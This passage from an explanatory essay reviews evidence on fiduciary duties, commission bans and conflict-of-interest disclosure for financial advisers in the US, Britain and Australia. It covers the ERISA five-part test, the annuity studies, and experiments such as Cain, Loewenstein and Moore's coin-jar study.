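The duty also reduced the number of broker firms by about 16%, or about half a firm in the average border county, which had three. This complicates the result, because the duty's expense alone could improve average advice if the worst firms happen to be the ones that leave.

Bhattacharya and colleagues separate the two explanations with a model. A firm chooses how distorted its advice will be, *a*, and earns

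*f*(*μ*) × *π*(*a*; *θ*) − *K*.

Here *μ* is the number of firms in the market, *f*(*μ*) is the number of clients each firm gets, *π* is the profit per client, *θ* is the firm's leaning towards distorted advice and *K* is its fixed cost. Suppose the duty only adds spending on lawyers, training and paperwork. Then *K* rises by the same amount whatever advice the firm gives, and some firms leave. The firms that stay have no reason to change their advice, *a*, and no kind of firm that was unprofitable becomes profitable. The range of advice on sale therefore cannot widen, so the best advice in a state with the duty cannot be better than the best in a state without it.

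Suppose instead that the duty makes bad advice expensive for the firm, for example because it expects to pay more damages. Profit per client then falls by a cost *c*(*a*) that rises with the distortion. This gives firms a reason to improve their advice, and better firms may enter the market, so clients can get unusually good advice that no firm offered before.

The researchers therefore looked at the very best sales. The share of brokers' sales with returns more than two percentage points above the norm for that border, month and client's age was 0.6% without the duty and 1.6% with it. The share did not change among the dually registered. The increase among brokers suggests better advice, though it could also have happened because mediocre sellers left. In a comparison of the same firm's sales on both sides of a border, returns did not improve with the duty, but most other features of the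 annuities did.

In a fuller version of the model, fitted to the data, higher fixed costs explain most of the fall in the number of firms but only about 2% of the improvement in advice. Advice improved mainly because bad advice had become more costly for brokers. Clients do not have to know about the duty for this to work. They can find out what their broker owed them in the course of complaining, going to arbitration or suing, and even an unsuccessful claim can be expensive for the broker.

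When Bhattacharya and colleagues simulated stricter duties, advice kept improving, though somewhat fewer firms entered the market. They also simulated a regulator that shuts out the firms with the worst advice. This helped savers much less, because the worst firms were not much worse than the others, and the remaining firms had no reason to change. The result is evidence against relying on exclusion alone, at least where poor advice is widespread in a trade.

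### Retirement savings and the five-part test

The largest fight over the duty has been about retirement savings, which come under a different law and regulator. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) makes anyone who gives investment advice to a workplace plan for a fee a fiduciary. The same definition applies to individual retirement accounts (IRAs), which people hold outside work. Fiduciary status restricts advisers more here than under securities law, because a fiduciary generally may not take pay that varies with his advice, or payments from third parties, unless he meets the conditions of an exemption.

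In 1975 the Labor Department narrowed the definition. Under its test, as the law firm Proskauer (2026) sets it out, a person gives investment advice only if he

1. values investments or recommends buying or selling them,
2. does so on a regular basis,
3. does so under a mutual agreement or understanding,
4. with the understanding that the advice will be a primary basis for investment decisions, and
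5. tailors the advice to the needs of the plan or account.

He is not a fiduciary adviser unless he meets all five conditions.

This suited the pensions of the time. According to the Department of Labor's *Retirement Security Rule* (2024), large employers and professional money managers then controlled most retirement assets. The 401(k), a workplace plan in which employees usually choose their own investments, did not yet exist. Today the most important advice a saver gets may come in a single conversation, when she leaves her job and has to decide whether to move her savings out of the employer's plan, which is called a rollover.

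Suppose a worker retires with $300,000 in her 401(k) and sees an insurance agent once. He recommends that she put all of it into an annuity that pays him a 7% commission, or $21,000. He has never advised her before and may never do so again, so he does not advise her "on a regular basis" and is not a fiduciary under the test. The Department of Labor (2024) complained that this is true no matter how reasonably she relied on him. A firm might also try to use the fourth condition to avoid fiduciary status, by writing in its paperwork that nobody should treat the advice as a primary basis for a decision.

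A retirement rollover is close to the worst case for someone who cannot check advice. She makes the decision once, so she cannot learn from experience, and the agent has no repeat business to lose. A person who asks an AI system one question about her pension would be just as exposed under any rule that applies only to regular dealings.

### What happened to sales after 2016

The Labor Department's 2016 rule would have imposed a fiduciary duty on almost everyone paid for recommendations to retirement savers. President Obama had announced the plan in 2015. Enforcement was due to begin in 2017, but the government delayed it, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018. By then, brokers and insurers had begun to comply.

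Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, used this episode to study variable annuities, of which Americans held more than $2.2 trillion in 2018. They found that sales were about four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. According to their working paper, the conflict arose from brokers' commissions, which ranged from nothing to more than 10% of the money invested, with a median of almost 7%, compared with about 2% for mutual funds. Each extra percentage point of annual expenses on an annuity was associated with 1.8 points more commission. An increase in commission of one standard deviation, or 2.3 points, was associated with 17% higher sales.

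An expensive annuity might have hidden merits that explain both its price and its sales, so the researchers compared versions of the same annuity that differed in expenses and commission. They found similar patterns. Firms selling the more expensive annuities also attracted more complaints, which would be surprising if their customers were getting something better.

After the Department issued the rule, sales of the most expensive quarter of annuities fell by 52%. Sales of cheap ones held steady, and insurers offered relatively more of them. The comparison is between sales before and after the rule, with no group of brokers unaffected by it, so other events may have contributed. But a general loss of interest in variable annuities should have reduced sales of the cheap ones too. The working paper estimates that investors' risk-adjusted returns rose by up to 92 basis points a year, compared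 with 25 in the border study, although the two figures cover different products and different changes in the law.

The rule allowed commissions under certain conditions, whereas Britain and Australia banned them. It never came fully into force, but the expectation of liability was apparently enough to change what brokers sold, even though few savers could have judged the difference.

### Whether small savers lose access

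Brokers and insurers objected that the duty would hurt the savers it was meant to protect. They argued that if every sale carried a risk of litigation, firms would charge more or drop small accounts, and a saver with $20,000 would get no advice instead of slightly biased advice. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026) reports that insurers made a similar case against a later version of the rule, arguing that the added liability would make one-off transactions more expensive.

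The objection has some support. Total sales of variable annuities fell by about 19% after the 2016 rule, and the border study found fewer broker firms. In the fitted model, the extra fixed cost fell almost entirely on local firms, with little effect on regional and national ones. Large companies can more easily afford the lawyers and compliance software that such a duty requires.

But fewer firms or sales need not mean that savers lost something they needed. Sales fell mainly for expensive annuities, and Egan and colleagues found no sign that brokers had cut service to less wealthy investors in particular. They calculate that investors as a whole still gained unless those who left the market lost more than 17 percentage points of return a year. An earlier version of the border study, by Bhattacharya and colleagues, found no fall in the volume of annuities sold. In Bhattacharya and colleagues'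 later model, the duty had almost no effect on entry in the quarter of counties with the fewest firms, where losing one would matter most.

Neither study follows people who might have sought advice but didn't. A saver who leaves her money in a low-fee workplace plan because no agent called on her may be better off, while one who keeps it in cash for thirty years is worse off. Sales records do not distinguish between these cases. On this evidence, a fiduciary duty appears to reduce access to advice less than the industry claimed, but nobody has measured the effect directly.

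### How the 1975 test came back

The 2016 rule was one of several attempts to replace or reinterpret the old test. Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026) traces these attempts to 2010.

| Labor Department's attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2010: proposed a wider definition of a fiduciary | Department withdrew it a year later |
| 2016: extended the duty to almost all paid recommendations | Appeal court struck it down in 2018 |
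| 2020–21: read "regular basis" to include the first advice in a lasting relationship | Courts rejected the reading in 2023 and 2025 |
| 2024: extended the duty to one-off advice from people who present themselves as trusted advisers | Courts suspended it in July 2024 and vacated it in March 2026 |

The first Trump administration's attempt, in 2020, was modest. Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* (2026) explains the reasoning that if an adviser recommends a rollover and expects to keep advising the saver about her new account, the rollover is the start of regular advice and should count as part of it. Two courts held that this did not fit the wording of the 1975 test.

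The Biden administration's 2024 rule dropped the requirement that an adviser regularly advise the same saver. An adviser would be a fiduciary if he said he was, or if he regularly made recommendations as part of his business and a reasonable investor would take his recommendation as expert advice, tailored to her and in her best interest. The appeals court had faulted the 2016 rule as too broad and beyond the Labor Department's powers, and the Department thought the new rule was narrow enough to survive. Two federal courts in Texas suspended it before it took effect.

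The case ended without a full trial of the question after the Department, under the second Trump administration, dropped its appeal in November 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas vacated the rule in its *Order and Final Judgment* (2026) of 12 March, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas did the same on 17 March. Both courts acted on unopposed motions. The Department of Labor's *Retirement Security Rule* (2026), the notice that carried out the orders, restored the 1975 text to the federal rulebook. In April the Department also said it would reinstate a 2005 opinion that advice to take a rollover does not usually make someone a fiduciary.

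An exemption from 2020 still lets advisers who meet the test earn commissions if they acknowledge in writing that they are fiduciaries, act in the saver's best interest and record their specific reasons for recommending a rollover. An inspector could examine those reasons long before anyone could judge the investment. The agent with the $21,000 commission does not have to keep such a record under ERISA, because he falls outside the test. The exemption also excludes advice that comes solely from an interactive website, which the 2024 changes would have covered.

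The two sides disagree about what creates a relationship of trust. When the Department of Labor (2026) announced the change, Daniel Aronowitz, who heads its benefits agency, said the 2024 rule had imposed fiduciary status on brokers and insurance agents where no such relationship existed. The British court in *Hopcraft* took a similar view of car dealers. The Biden administration argued that agents who present themselves as experts acting for the saver invite trust and should have to honour it. Basing the duty on past dealings rewards agents for keeping the relationship short. If the duty depended instead on how agents present themselves, they could avoid it only by making clear that they were salesmen, which would at least put the saver on her guard.

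Opponents of the 2024 rule also argue that other rules protect savers well enough. Regulation Best Interest covers brokers' advice on rollovers, and all fifty states have adopted best-interest standards for annuity sales. The Labor Department replied in 2024 that Regulation Best Interest did not cover many common retirement products, including fixed indexed annuities, and that the model for most of the state rules was weaker than its own rule. Neither annuity study settles this, because their data predate these standards.

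### Advisers with misconduct records

How well even a strict duty protects clients depends on what happens to advisers who break it. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, examined the records of American financial advisers, including brokers, from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely to offend later as the average adviser. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them. These firms tended to have worse misconduct records.

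Clients could have avoided many of these advisers, because FINRA publishes their disciplinary histories on a free website. Egan, Matvos and Seru suggest that some firms survive by serving customers who do not know to look there. Misconduct was more common in counties with many elderly or less educated residents. This problem differs from unverifiable advice because the disciplinary records were easy to check, but the same clients are likely to suffer from both.

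The records also leave out most of what the annuity studies found. They depend largely on clients' complaints and regulators' cases, so they are more likely to include unauthorised trades and forged signatures than a recommendation that costs a saver a quarter of a percentage point a year. An adviser who steered every client towards products with higher commissions may therefore still have a clean record.

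### Advisers who follow their own bad advice

Advisers can give bad advice in good faith. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero compared what a large group of Canadian advisers recommended with how they invested their own money. The advisers and their clients both traded often, chased funds that had recently done well and preferred expensive, actively managed ones. Both groups' net returns trailed the benchmarks by about 3% a year.

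These advisers seem to have sincerely believed their mistaken advice. They held expensive funds themselves and kept investing in the same way after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to convince that the funds were good.

A duty of loyalty does little about an adviser's sincere but mistaken beliefs. He already treats his client as he treats himself, and he could truthfully swear that he recommended what he thought best. He might in principle have breached the duty of care, but a court would ask what a competent colleague would have done, and many of his colleagues bought the same funds. Disclosing his commission would not correct his beliefs either.

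A conflict of interest may shape an adviser's beliefs before he gives any advice. A firm that depends on commissions has good reason to hire people who sincerely believe in expensive funds, and to train the rest until they do. A test comparing the same adviser's recommendations with and without a commission could then find no difference, even though commissions were the reason he held those beliefs.

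## Commission bans for financial advisers in Britain and Australia

Britain banned commissions on new retail investment advice from 31 December 2012, and Australia's ban became compulsory in July 2013. Such a ban can be enforced without anyone judging the advice, because a regulator can look for the payment in a firm's accounts. It might also improve advice that is sincere but mistaken, because firms would have less reason to favour advisers who believe in expensive funds.

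### What Britain banned

Before the ban, British savers seldom paid anything at the meeting. The fund company or insurer paid the adviser and recovered the money through the product's charges. Many clients wrongly believed that the advice was free, according to the FCA's *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016). (The Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA, took over from the Financial Services Authority, or FSA, in 2013 as the regulator of financial advice.)

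The reform, called the Retail Distribution Review, made advisers set their own charges and agree them with the client. Under the rules in the FSA's *Distribution of retail investments* (2010), a fund company could still deduct the adviser's fee from the client's investment and pass it on, but could no longer set the amount. The reform also raised the minimum qualification from Level 3 to Level 4, roughly equivalent to the first year of a degree. Professional bodies would check that their members held the new qualification, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FSA confirms professionalism aspects of RDR* (2011). Because the ban and the new qualification were introduced together, it is hard to separate their effects on the quality of advice.

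The ban did not cover commission on life and income protection insurance, on mortgages or on investments that advisers sold without giving advice. Advisers could also keep receiving trail commission, a regular payment that lasts as long as the client holds the product, on anything they had sold before the ban.

Suppose a client had £10,000 in an old fund and her adviser told her to add another £10,000. Under guidance in the FSA's *Distribution of retail investments* (2012), he kept earning trail commission on the first £10,000 but earned none on the second. If he told her to move the money to a cheaper fund, the trail commission stopped. The exemption from the commission ban therefore rewarded him for telling her to stay in the old fund. The FSA promised to act against advisers who recommended keeping expensive products for this reason, but the payments continued. Ellis, in *FCA has 'no immediate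 plans' to deal with pre-RDR trail commission*, reports that the regulator later considered ending them but did not.

### Cheaper products and dearer advice

The consultancy Europe Economics assessed the ban's first two years for the FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014). Sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, and sales of those that had paid little or none rose. This happened just as the rules took effect, so the ban is a likelier cause than slower trends such as the growth of online investment platforms. Commission fell from 56% of advisers' revenue from retail investments in 2013 to 16% in 2019, according to the FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020).

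Product charges fell too, by at least the amount of the old commissions. Financial Planning Today's *RDR key to investors paying over a fifth less in fees* reports that the average annual fee on one platform's 100 most popular funds fell from 1.32% to 1.03%. Clients now pay the adviser separately, so part of any such fall only changes who collects the money. Europe Economics found that at least some clients were paying more for advice, but it could not tell whether the total cost of investing had risen or fallen.

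The rate at which customers let policies lapse hardly changed after Britain banned commissions, although the data cover only insurers' products. The FSA had hoped that people would keep their investments for longer, because advisers would have less reason to move clients from one product to another.

By 2019, advisers charged an average of 2.4% of the sum invested for initial advice and 0.8% a year after that. More than 80% of ongoing services cost exactly 0.5%, 0.75% or 1% a year, and the FCA found no noticeable difference between what cheap and expensive services offered. Clients could now see the price, but few used it to shop around, and most firms lost fewer than 5% of their regular clients to rivals each year. Although 72% of clients thought their fee was good value or about right, only 24% strongly agreed that they understood what advice costs.

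Fees can also bias advice. Europe Economics found that most firms chose to charge only if the client went ahead with the investment. Suppose a worker asks whether to give up a guaranteed company pension in exchange for £300,000 to invest. An adviser charging 2.4% on this basis earns £7,200 if she makes the transfer and nothing if he persuades her to keep the pension.

The FCA's reviews suggest that charging clients only if a pension transfer went ahead affected the advice they received. In 2016 the FCA judged 93% of investment and pension advice suitable. It later reviewed advice on transfers out of guaranteed pensions, concentrating on the busiest firms, and found 60% of the 2018 cases suitable and 17% unsuitable. The remaining files were incomplete. The busiest firms may not be typical, and these transfers are harder to advise on, so the charges may not explain the whole difference. In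 October 2020 the FCA banned charges that depend on the transfer going ahead, with a few exceptions.

### The advice gap

In its 2016 review, the FCA used the term "advice gap" for people who cannot get the help they need at a price they are willing to pay. Much of the gap comes from fixed costs. Firms told the regulator that taking on a new client costs about £1,000, mostly for gathering the client's information. At an initial fee of 2.4%, a client must invest about £42,000 for the fee to cover this. Most people who had no adviser but were willing to pay for one expected to pay no more than £250.

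Critics blamed the ban for the advice gap. International Adviser reported that Garry Heath, a former head of an advisers' trade association, claimed the gap had grown since the reform and left 3.5 million people "divorced from advice". The share of firms that asked for a portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015, which is some evidence that firms moved towards richer clients.

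Europe Economics found little sign that advice had become much less available, since most advisers were willing to take on more clients. It accepted that some firms had dropped poorer clients but thought other firms had probably picked them up. It also thought the ban had led some people to decide that advice was not worth the price, once they could see what the price was. The FCA argued that many of them may have been right, given how little they had to invest.

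Banks had served many people with modest savings, and their staff made up most of the advisers who left between 2011 and 2014. The ban was one reason they left, but selling through branches was also becoming less profitable, and the banks were paying compensation for earlier mis-selling.

The estimate of how many advisers left depends on the starting date. The FCA found a small increase, from an estimated 35,000 advisers in 2012 to about 36,400 at the end of 2019. But Miller's *Ten things the Cass Business School found out about your sector* gives figures of 40,000 at the end of 2011 and 31,000 at the start of 2013. By that count, nearly a quarter left in the run-up to the ban.

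The share of adults who had taken regulated advice in the previous year was 6% in the FCA's 2017 survey, 8% in 2020 and 9% in 2024. These figures rule out a continuing collapse, but they start four years after the ban, so they cannot show whether it caused an earlier fall. Purchases without advice were growing anyway, from 33% to 66% of retail investment sales over a nine-year period that began well before the ban, according to International Business Times' *FCA and Treasury find clear need for intervention*. Most plausibly, the ban widened an existing advice gap, but nobody measured by how much.

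### Australia's ban and its exemptions

Australia's commission ban followed the collapse of Storm Financial, an advice firm in Queensland, in early 2009. Storm had encouraged clients to borrow against their homes and invest the money in shares. It took a percentage of what they invested, so it earned more when they borrowed more.

The resulting laws, the Future of Financial Advice reforms, banned "conflicted remuneration", meaning any benefit that could reasonably be expected to influence the advice a retail client gets. They also stopped advisers from charging percentage fees on borrowed money, as Storm had done. Advisers had to act in the client's best interests, and new clients had to renew any ongoing fee every two years.

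Australia's ban, like Britain's, left out most life insurance and let older commissions continue. Advisers who sold life insurance could earn more than a year's premium upfront, which gave them a reason to replace policies that were still good. In 2014 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the markets regulator, examined a sample of life insurance advice. It found that 45% of the advice failed to meet the legal standard where the adviser took a large upfront commission, compared with 7% under other payment arrangements. Advisers who chose large upfront commissions may have been worse to begin with, but the difference is very large. The government capped these commissions in stages rather than banning them, and since 2020 the limit has been 60% of the first year's premium.

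The reforms did little about qualifications, and an Australian could still become an adviser after a short course. A separate 2017 law required new advisers to have a degree, pass an exam and complete a year of supervised work. Existing advisers also had to pass the exam. They had until January 2026 to meet the education standard, although the government later exempted many with long experience and clean records.

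### What the royal commission found

In 2018 a royal commission under Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, held public hearings on misconduct in Australian finance. Its final report, in February 2019, described how large firms had charged clients every year for advice they never received. In one case, an adviser in the Commonwealth Bank's group knew that a client had died but kept charging fees for more than ten years.

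The commission ban could not prevent these fees, because clients themselves paid them through deductions from their investments that they seldom noticed. Any client could have checked whether a meeting had taken place, so the problem was not unverifiable advice. By the end of 2022, six large institutions had paid or offered A$4.7 billion in compensation for the fees and for bad advice, according to ASIC.

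The other main problem was that banks and insurers owned both the advice firms and the products. The group profited when an adviser recommended its fund, even if he received no commission. In January 2018 ASIC published a study of the five largest groups. Their own products made up 21% of the lists advisers could choose from, but received 68% of the money clients invested. ASIC also examined 200 cases in which advisers had moved clients into the group's own pension products. In 75% of them the adviser had not shown that he met the best-interests duty, and in 10% the client was likely to end up significantly worse off.

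Hayne doubted that firms could manage such conflicts, but he did not recommend that the law separate advice from products. He recommended ending the older commissions, which Parliament banned from January 2021, and making clients renew ongoing fees every year. The big banks largely left the advice business voluntarily.

Australia had about 28,000 advisers at the end of 2018 and about 16,000 five years later. The research firm Adviser Ratings put the typical annual fee at around A$2,500 in 2018 and A$3,500 in 2021. The exam, the banks' departure and the loss of the older commissions all came within a few years, so the original ban can account for only part of the fall in advisers and the rise in fees.

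### Free help from firms that sell products

Both countries have since tried to reach people who will not pay for full advice. The FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) estimates that the market fails to serve around 23 million people properly. To help them, the FCA finalised rules in February 2026 that let authorised firms offer "targeted support" from 6 April. A firm defines a group of customers with similar needs and prepares a suggestion that suits the group. A bank might suggest a share fund to customers who have kept large sums in cash for years and have no expensive debts. The firm does not have to study each customer's finances in depth, so the service costs far less than full advice.

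The ban on commissions still applies, except that firms may take a fee for referring customers to a broker who compares annuities across the whole market. Someone has to pay for free help, as advertisers do for some chatbots, and the FCA lets firms cover the cost from other businesses in the same group. A bank can therefore pay for its suggestions with profits from the investment funds it runs. ASIC found this kind of conflict in the Australian groups. Seven respondents to the FCA's consultation warned that the arrangement could undermine the openness that the 2012 reform established.

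The FCA had planned to make firms disclose the arrangement to customers, but dropped the idea after firms said it would be hard to explain. Firms must still show that their products offer fair value, and must tell customers if a product costs more through targeted support than through another route.

Australia has moved in a similar direction. In 2022 a government review by the lawyer Michelle Levy recommended letting banks, insurers and pension funds give simple advice through staff who are not fully qualified advisers. In December 2024 the government announced a new class of adviser with less training, who would answer simple questions and could not charge fees or take commissions. Their employers would have to pay for them, and many of those employers sell financial products.

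### Biased advice or none

Regulators have accepted these conflicts because going without advice can cost more than biased advice. In an illustration from the FCA's consumer research, £10,000 grew to £11,720 in cash between 2008 and 2018, and to £21,905 if invested. A saver whose commission-paid adviser chose a product costing an extra percentage point a year would have finished with about £19,800 (£21,905 × 0.99¹⁰), roughly £8,100 more than in cash.

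If a ban removes the extra cost, each saver who still invests gains about £2,100, while each one who stays in cash because she will not pay a visible fee loses about £8,100. Let *s* be the share who stay in cash. Savers as a group are then better off with the ban only if

2,100 × (1 − *s*) > 8,100 × *s*,

which means that *s* has to be below about 21%. The decade began around a market crash, which probably flatters investing, and a saver put off by the fee could have bought a cheap fund without advice. Bad advice can also do far more harm than an extra percentage point a year. Many of Storm's clients would have been much better off in cash. But on these figures, a ban that cleans up advice for four savers and drives a fifth out of the market achieves almost nothing overall, and the people it drives out are likely to be those with the least to invest.

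## Disclosure of conflicts of interest by advisers and doctors

Disclosure is part of almost every policy on conflicts of interest, and it seems to avoid this trade-off. An adviser who has to reveal his commission can still earn it, so savers who won't pay a fee keep their access to advice and can allow for the bias. But clients have to work out how much the conflict has biased the advice, and the adviser may change his advice once he knows they are aware of the conflict. Experiments since 2005 suggest that both problems are serious.

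### The jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure by asking people to guess the value of jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title reports the experiment in full. The researchers assigned 147 students to be either advisers or clients. Each of the six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that its value lay between $10 and $30. Clients read an adviser's written suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and then guessed.

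A client earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing for a guess more than $5 off. In one condition, advisers were paid on the same scale, and clients knew this. In the other two, advisers earned more the further the client guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. Clients in one of these conditions were told about the conflict in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion, while clients in the other were not told. Advisers also recorded what they really thought each jar was worth, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could tell exaggeration from honest error.

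The table gives averages over the six jars, whose true average value was $18.16.

| | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
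| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers suggested about $3 more than they privately believed when their conflict was hidden, and about $7 more when it was disclosed. Clients who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more heavily. The gap between the average suggestion and the average guess grew by $2.67, from $3.35 (20.16 − 16.81) to $6.02 (24.16 − 18.14). But the average suggestion rose by $4.00, so the average guess still rose by $1.33.

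The increases in exaggeration and in clients' errors were statistically significant, but the increases in discounting and in the guesses themselves were not, and the fall in clients' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold. The warned clients' average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right, but they earned less because their individual guesses missed by more in both directions. Clients learned from the note that the advice was probably too high but not by how much, and they seem to have subtracted very different amounts. Most people also underestimated the value of the jars, so an adviser who exaggerated could accidentally give a more accurate figure.

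A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided that problem by using houses near the university that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each client kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500, those with a hidden conflict $236,000 and those with a disclosed one $255,000. This time, disclosure made clients discount the advice significantly more, which tended to bring them closer to the true price. Cain nevertheless reports that the effects on earnings were similar to those in the first experiment.

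### Why advisers exaggerate and clients under-correct

Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser expects the client to discount his advice and inflates it to compensate. The other is moral licence. Most advisers feel some guilt about misleading a client, but less once they have warned the client of the conflict. The coin experiment cannot separate the two explanations, though Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later studied both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

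The clients' difficulty arises partly because people in general find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, even when they know it is worthless. Cain and Moore showed this by asking 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read that the number was random, or that its source might have had a motive. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

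Disclosing a conflict of interest can make an adviser more persuasive. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers of a blog took a disclosed conflict as a sign that the blogger knew the subject. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about the disclosure, but few people may do so when they see a "Sponsored" label on an AI system's recommendation.

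### Pressure to follow advice that clients distrust

A client who recognizes that advice is biased may still follow it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited passers-by in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisers and clients. Each client chose between two lotteries with small prizes. Lottery A was clearly better, and 98% of people in a pre-test preferred it. But most advisers could win a prize themselves only if the client chose lottery B. The adviser gave the client a form with the full list of prizes and a recommendation, then watched the client decide.

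The share of clients who chose the worse lottery rose from 42% when advisers hid their interest to 76% when advisers disclosed it on the form. Among clients advised to choose the worse lottery, those who had read the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but felt more uncomfortable about refusing the advice. In a version with prizes worth up to $50, the share choosing the worse lottery rose from 30% without disclosure to 75% with it.

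Sah and colleagues compare hearing such a disclosure to meeting a beggar. Once both sides know what the adviser stands to gain, the disclosure works as a request for a favour. A related pressure is the fear that refusing the advice will look like an accusation, which Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) studied mainly in medical scenarios in *Insinuation Anxiety*. The American Medical Association's code requires doctors who refer patients to a facility they partly own to tell them about that stake. A patient who then asks to go elsewhere comes close to saying that her doctor made the referral for the money.

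The pressure on clients weakened when the adviser was less involved in the disclosure, as expected if the pressure is social. In a later experiment, 77% of clients chose the worse lottery when the adviser disclosed his own interest. When the experimenters disclosed it instead, 60% chose the worse lottery if the adviser knew the client had been told, and 43% if he did not know.

Privacy and a cooling-off period also reduced the harm that disclosure did. After a disclosure, 71% of clients chose the worse lottery in front of the adviser, but only 41% still wanted it when they could reconsider in private. Of those who made their only decision in private, 42% chose it. The comparable figures without any disclosure were 21% and 12%, so clients would still have done better if they had never heard about the conflict.

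These clients could see from the prize lists that the advice was bad, so the experiment isolates the effect of social pressure. A client who cannot check the advice, however, cannot tell how much he will lose by following it out of politeness. This pressure is probably weaker with AI advice, because a person who ignores a chatbot has nobody to offend.

The lottery experiment also produced some evidence of moral licence. Advisers whose clients had chosen B could privately pick either lottery for themselves. Only 33% picked the better one when the conflict was hidden, compared with 62% when it was disclosed. Without disclosure, the advisers who picked the worse lottery seemed to need to believe their own recommendation. In the version with larger prizes, the difference was in the same direction but smaller and not statistically significant.

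### Conflicts that advisers can refuse

In all these experiments, the researchers imposed the conflict on the adviser, but in *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers turn it down. Clients saw a small corner of a large grid of dots and guessed how many dots in the whole grid were filled. They earned $5 if they came within ten of the answer, which the advisers knew. In a first experiment, all advisers earned more if the client guessed too high, and disclosure backfired as before. Advisers' suggestions averaged 29 dots too high when the conflict was hidden and 92 too high when they had to disclose it.

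In the second experiment, advisers chose between earning $5 if the client was accurate and $10 if the client guessed at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the conflict of interest by choosing the $10 option. Only 33% did when they knew that the client would learn of their choice. With disclosure, the average suggestion was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and the share of clients who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Advisers who refused the conflict earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it, and most of those who refused gave an ethical reason.

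A third experiment added voluntary disclosure. With no disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 24% when it was optional. Under the optional rule, every adviser who refused the conflict told the client so. Clients knew when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, so not disclosing looked suspicious. Outside the laboratory, people often overlook what an adviser leaves out, and an optional rule would then be less effective.

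Disclosure protected these clients because it led advisers to decline conflicts of interest before giving advice, so the clients did not have to correct for bias themselves. The few advisers who accepted a conflict under compulsory disclosure in the third experiment still gave suggestions that were about 146 dots too high. The result therefore applies to a doctor who can decline a drug company's dinner. It offers little help with the Swiss dentists, who would still earn money from fillings after disclosing that they did.

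In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) object more broadly to favourable results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Advisers in dot-counting experiments know the right answer, but a doctor who has come to believe in a sponsor's drug may see nothing wrong with taking the sponsor's money. The Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves similarly believed in their own advice.

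In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition would not help clients who never find out that an adviser misled them.

### The Open Payments register

Medicine provides the largest test of disclosure outside the laboratory. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) reports that drug companies paid American doctors $3.6 billion in 2019. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report such payments to the federal government, which publishes them in an online register called Open Payments. Companies had to start recording payments in August 2013, and the first data appeared in September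 2014, according to *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*.

The register lists the value, nature and purpose of payments of about $10 or more. Anyone can search it or download the raw data, and companies that fail to report can face penalties of up to $1.15 million. In 2021 the government extended it beyond physicians and teaching hospitals to other prescribers, such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

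A patient who looks up her doctor might find that he received $2,700 in payments last year, about the average among physicians who received any. She would then have to decide whether the money influenced what he prescribed her. In a randomised trial by Rose and colleagues, patients who were told about their own doctors' payments became more aware of them but kept their appointments and trusted their doctors as before. These patients may have judged the payments harmless, or may have had no other doctor to go to.

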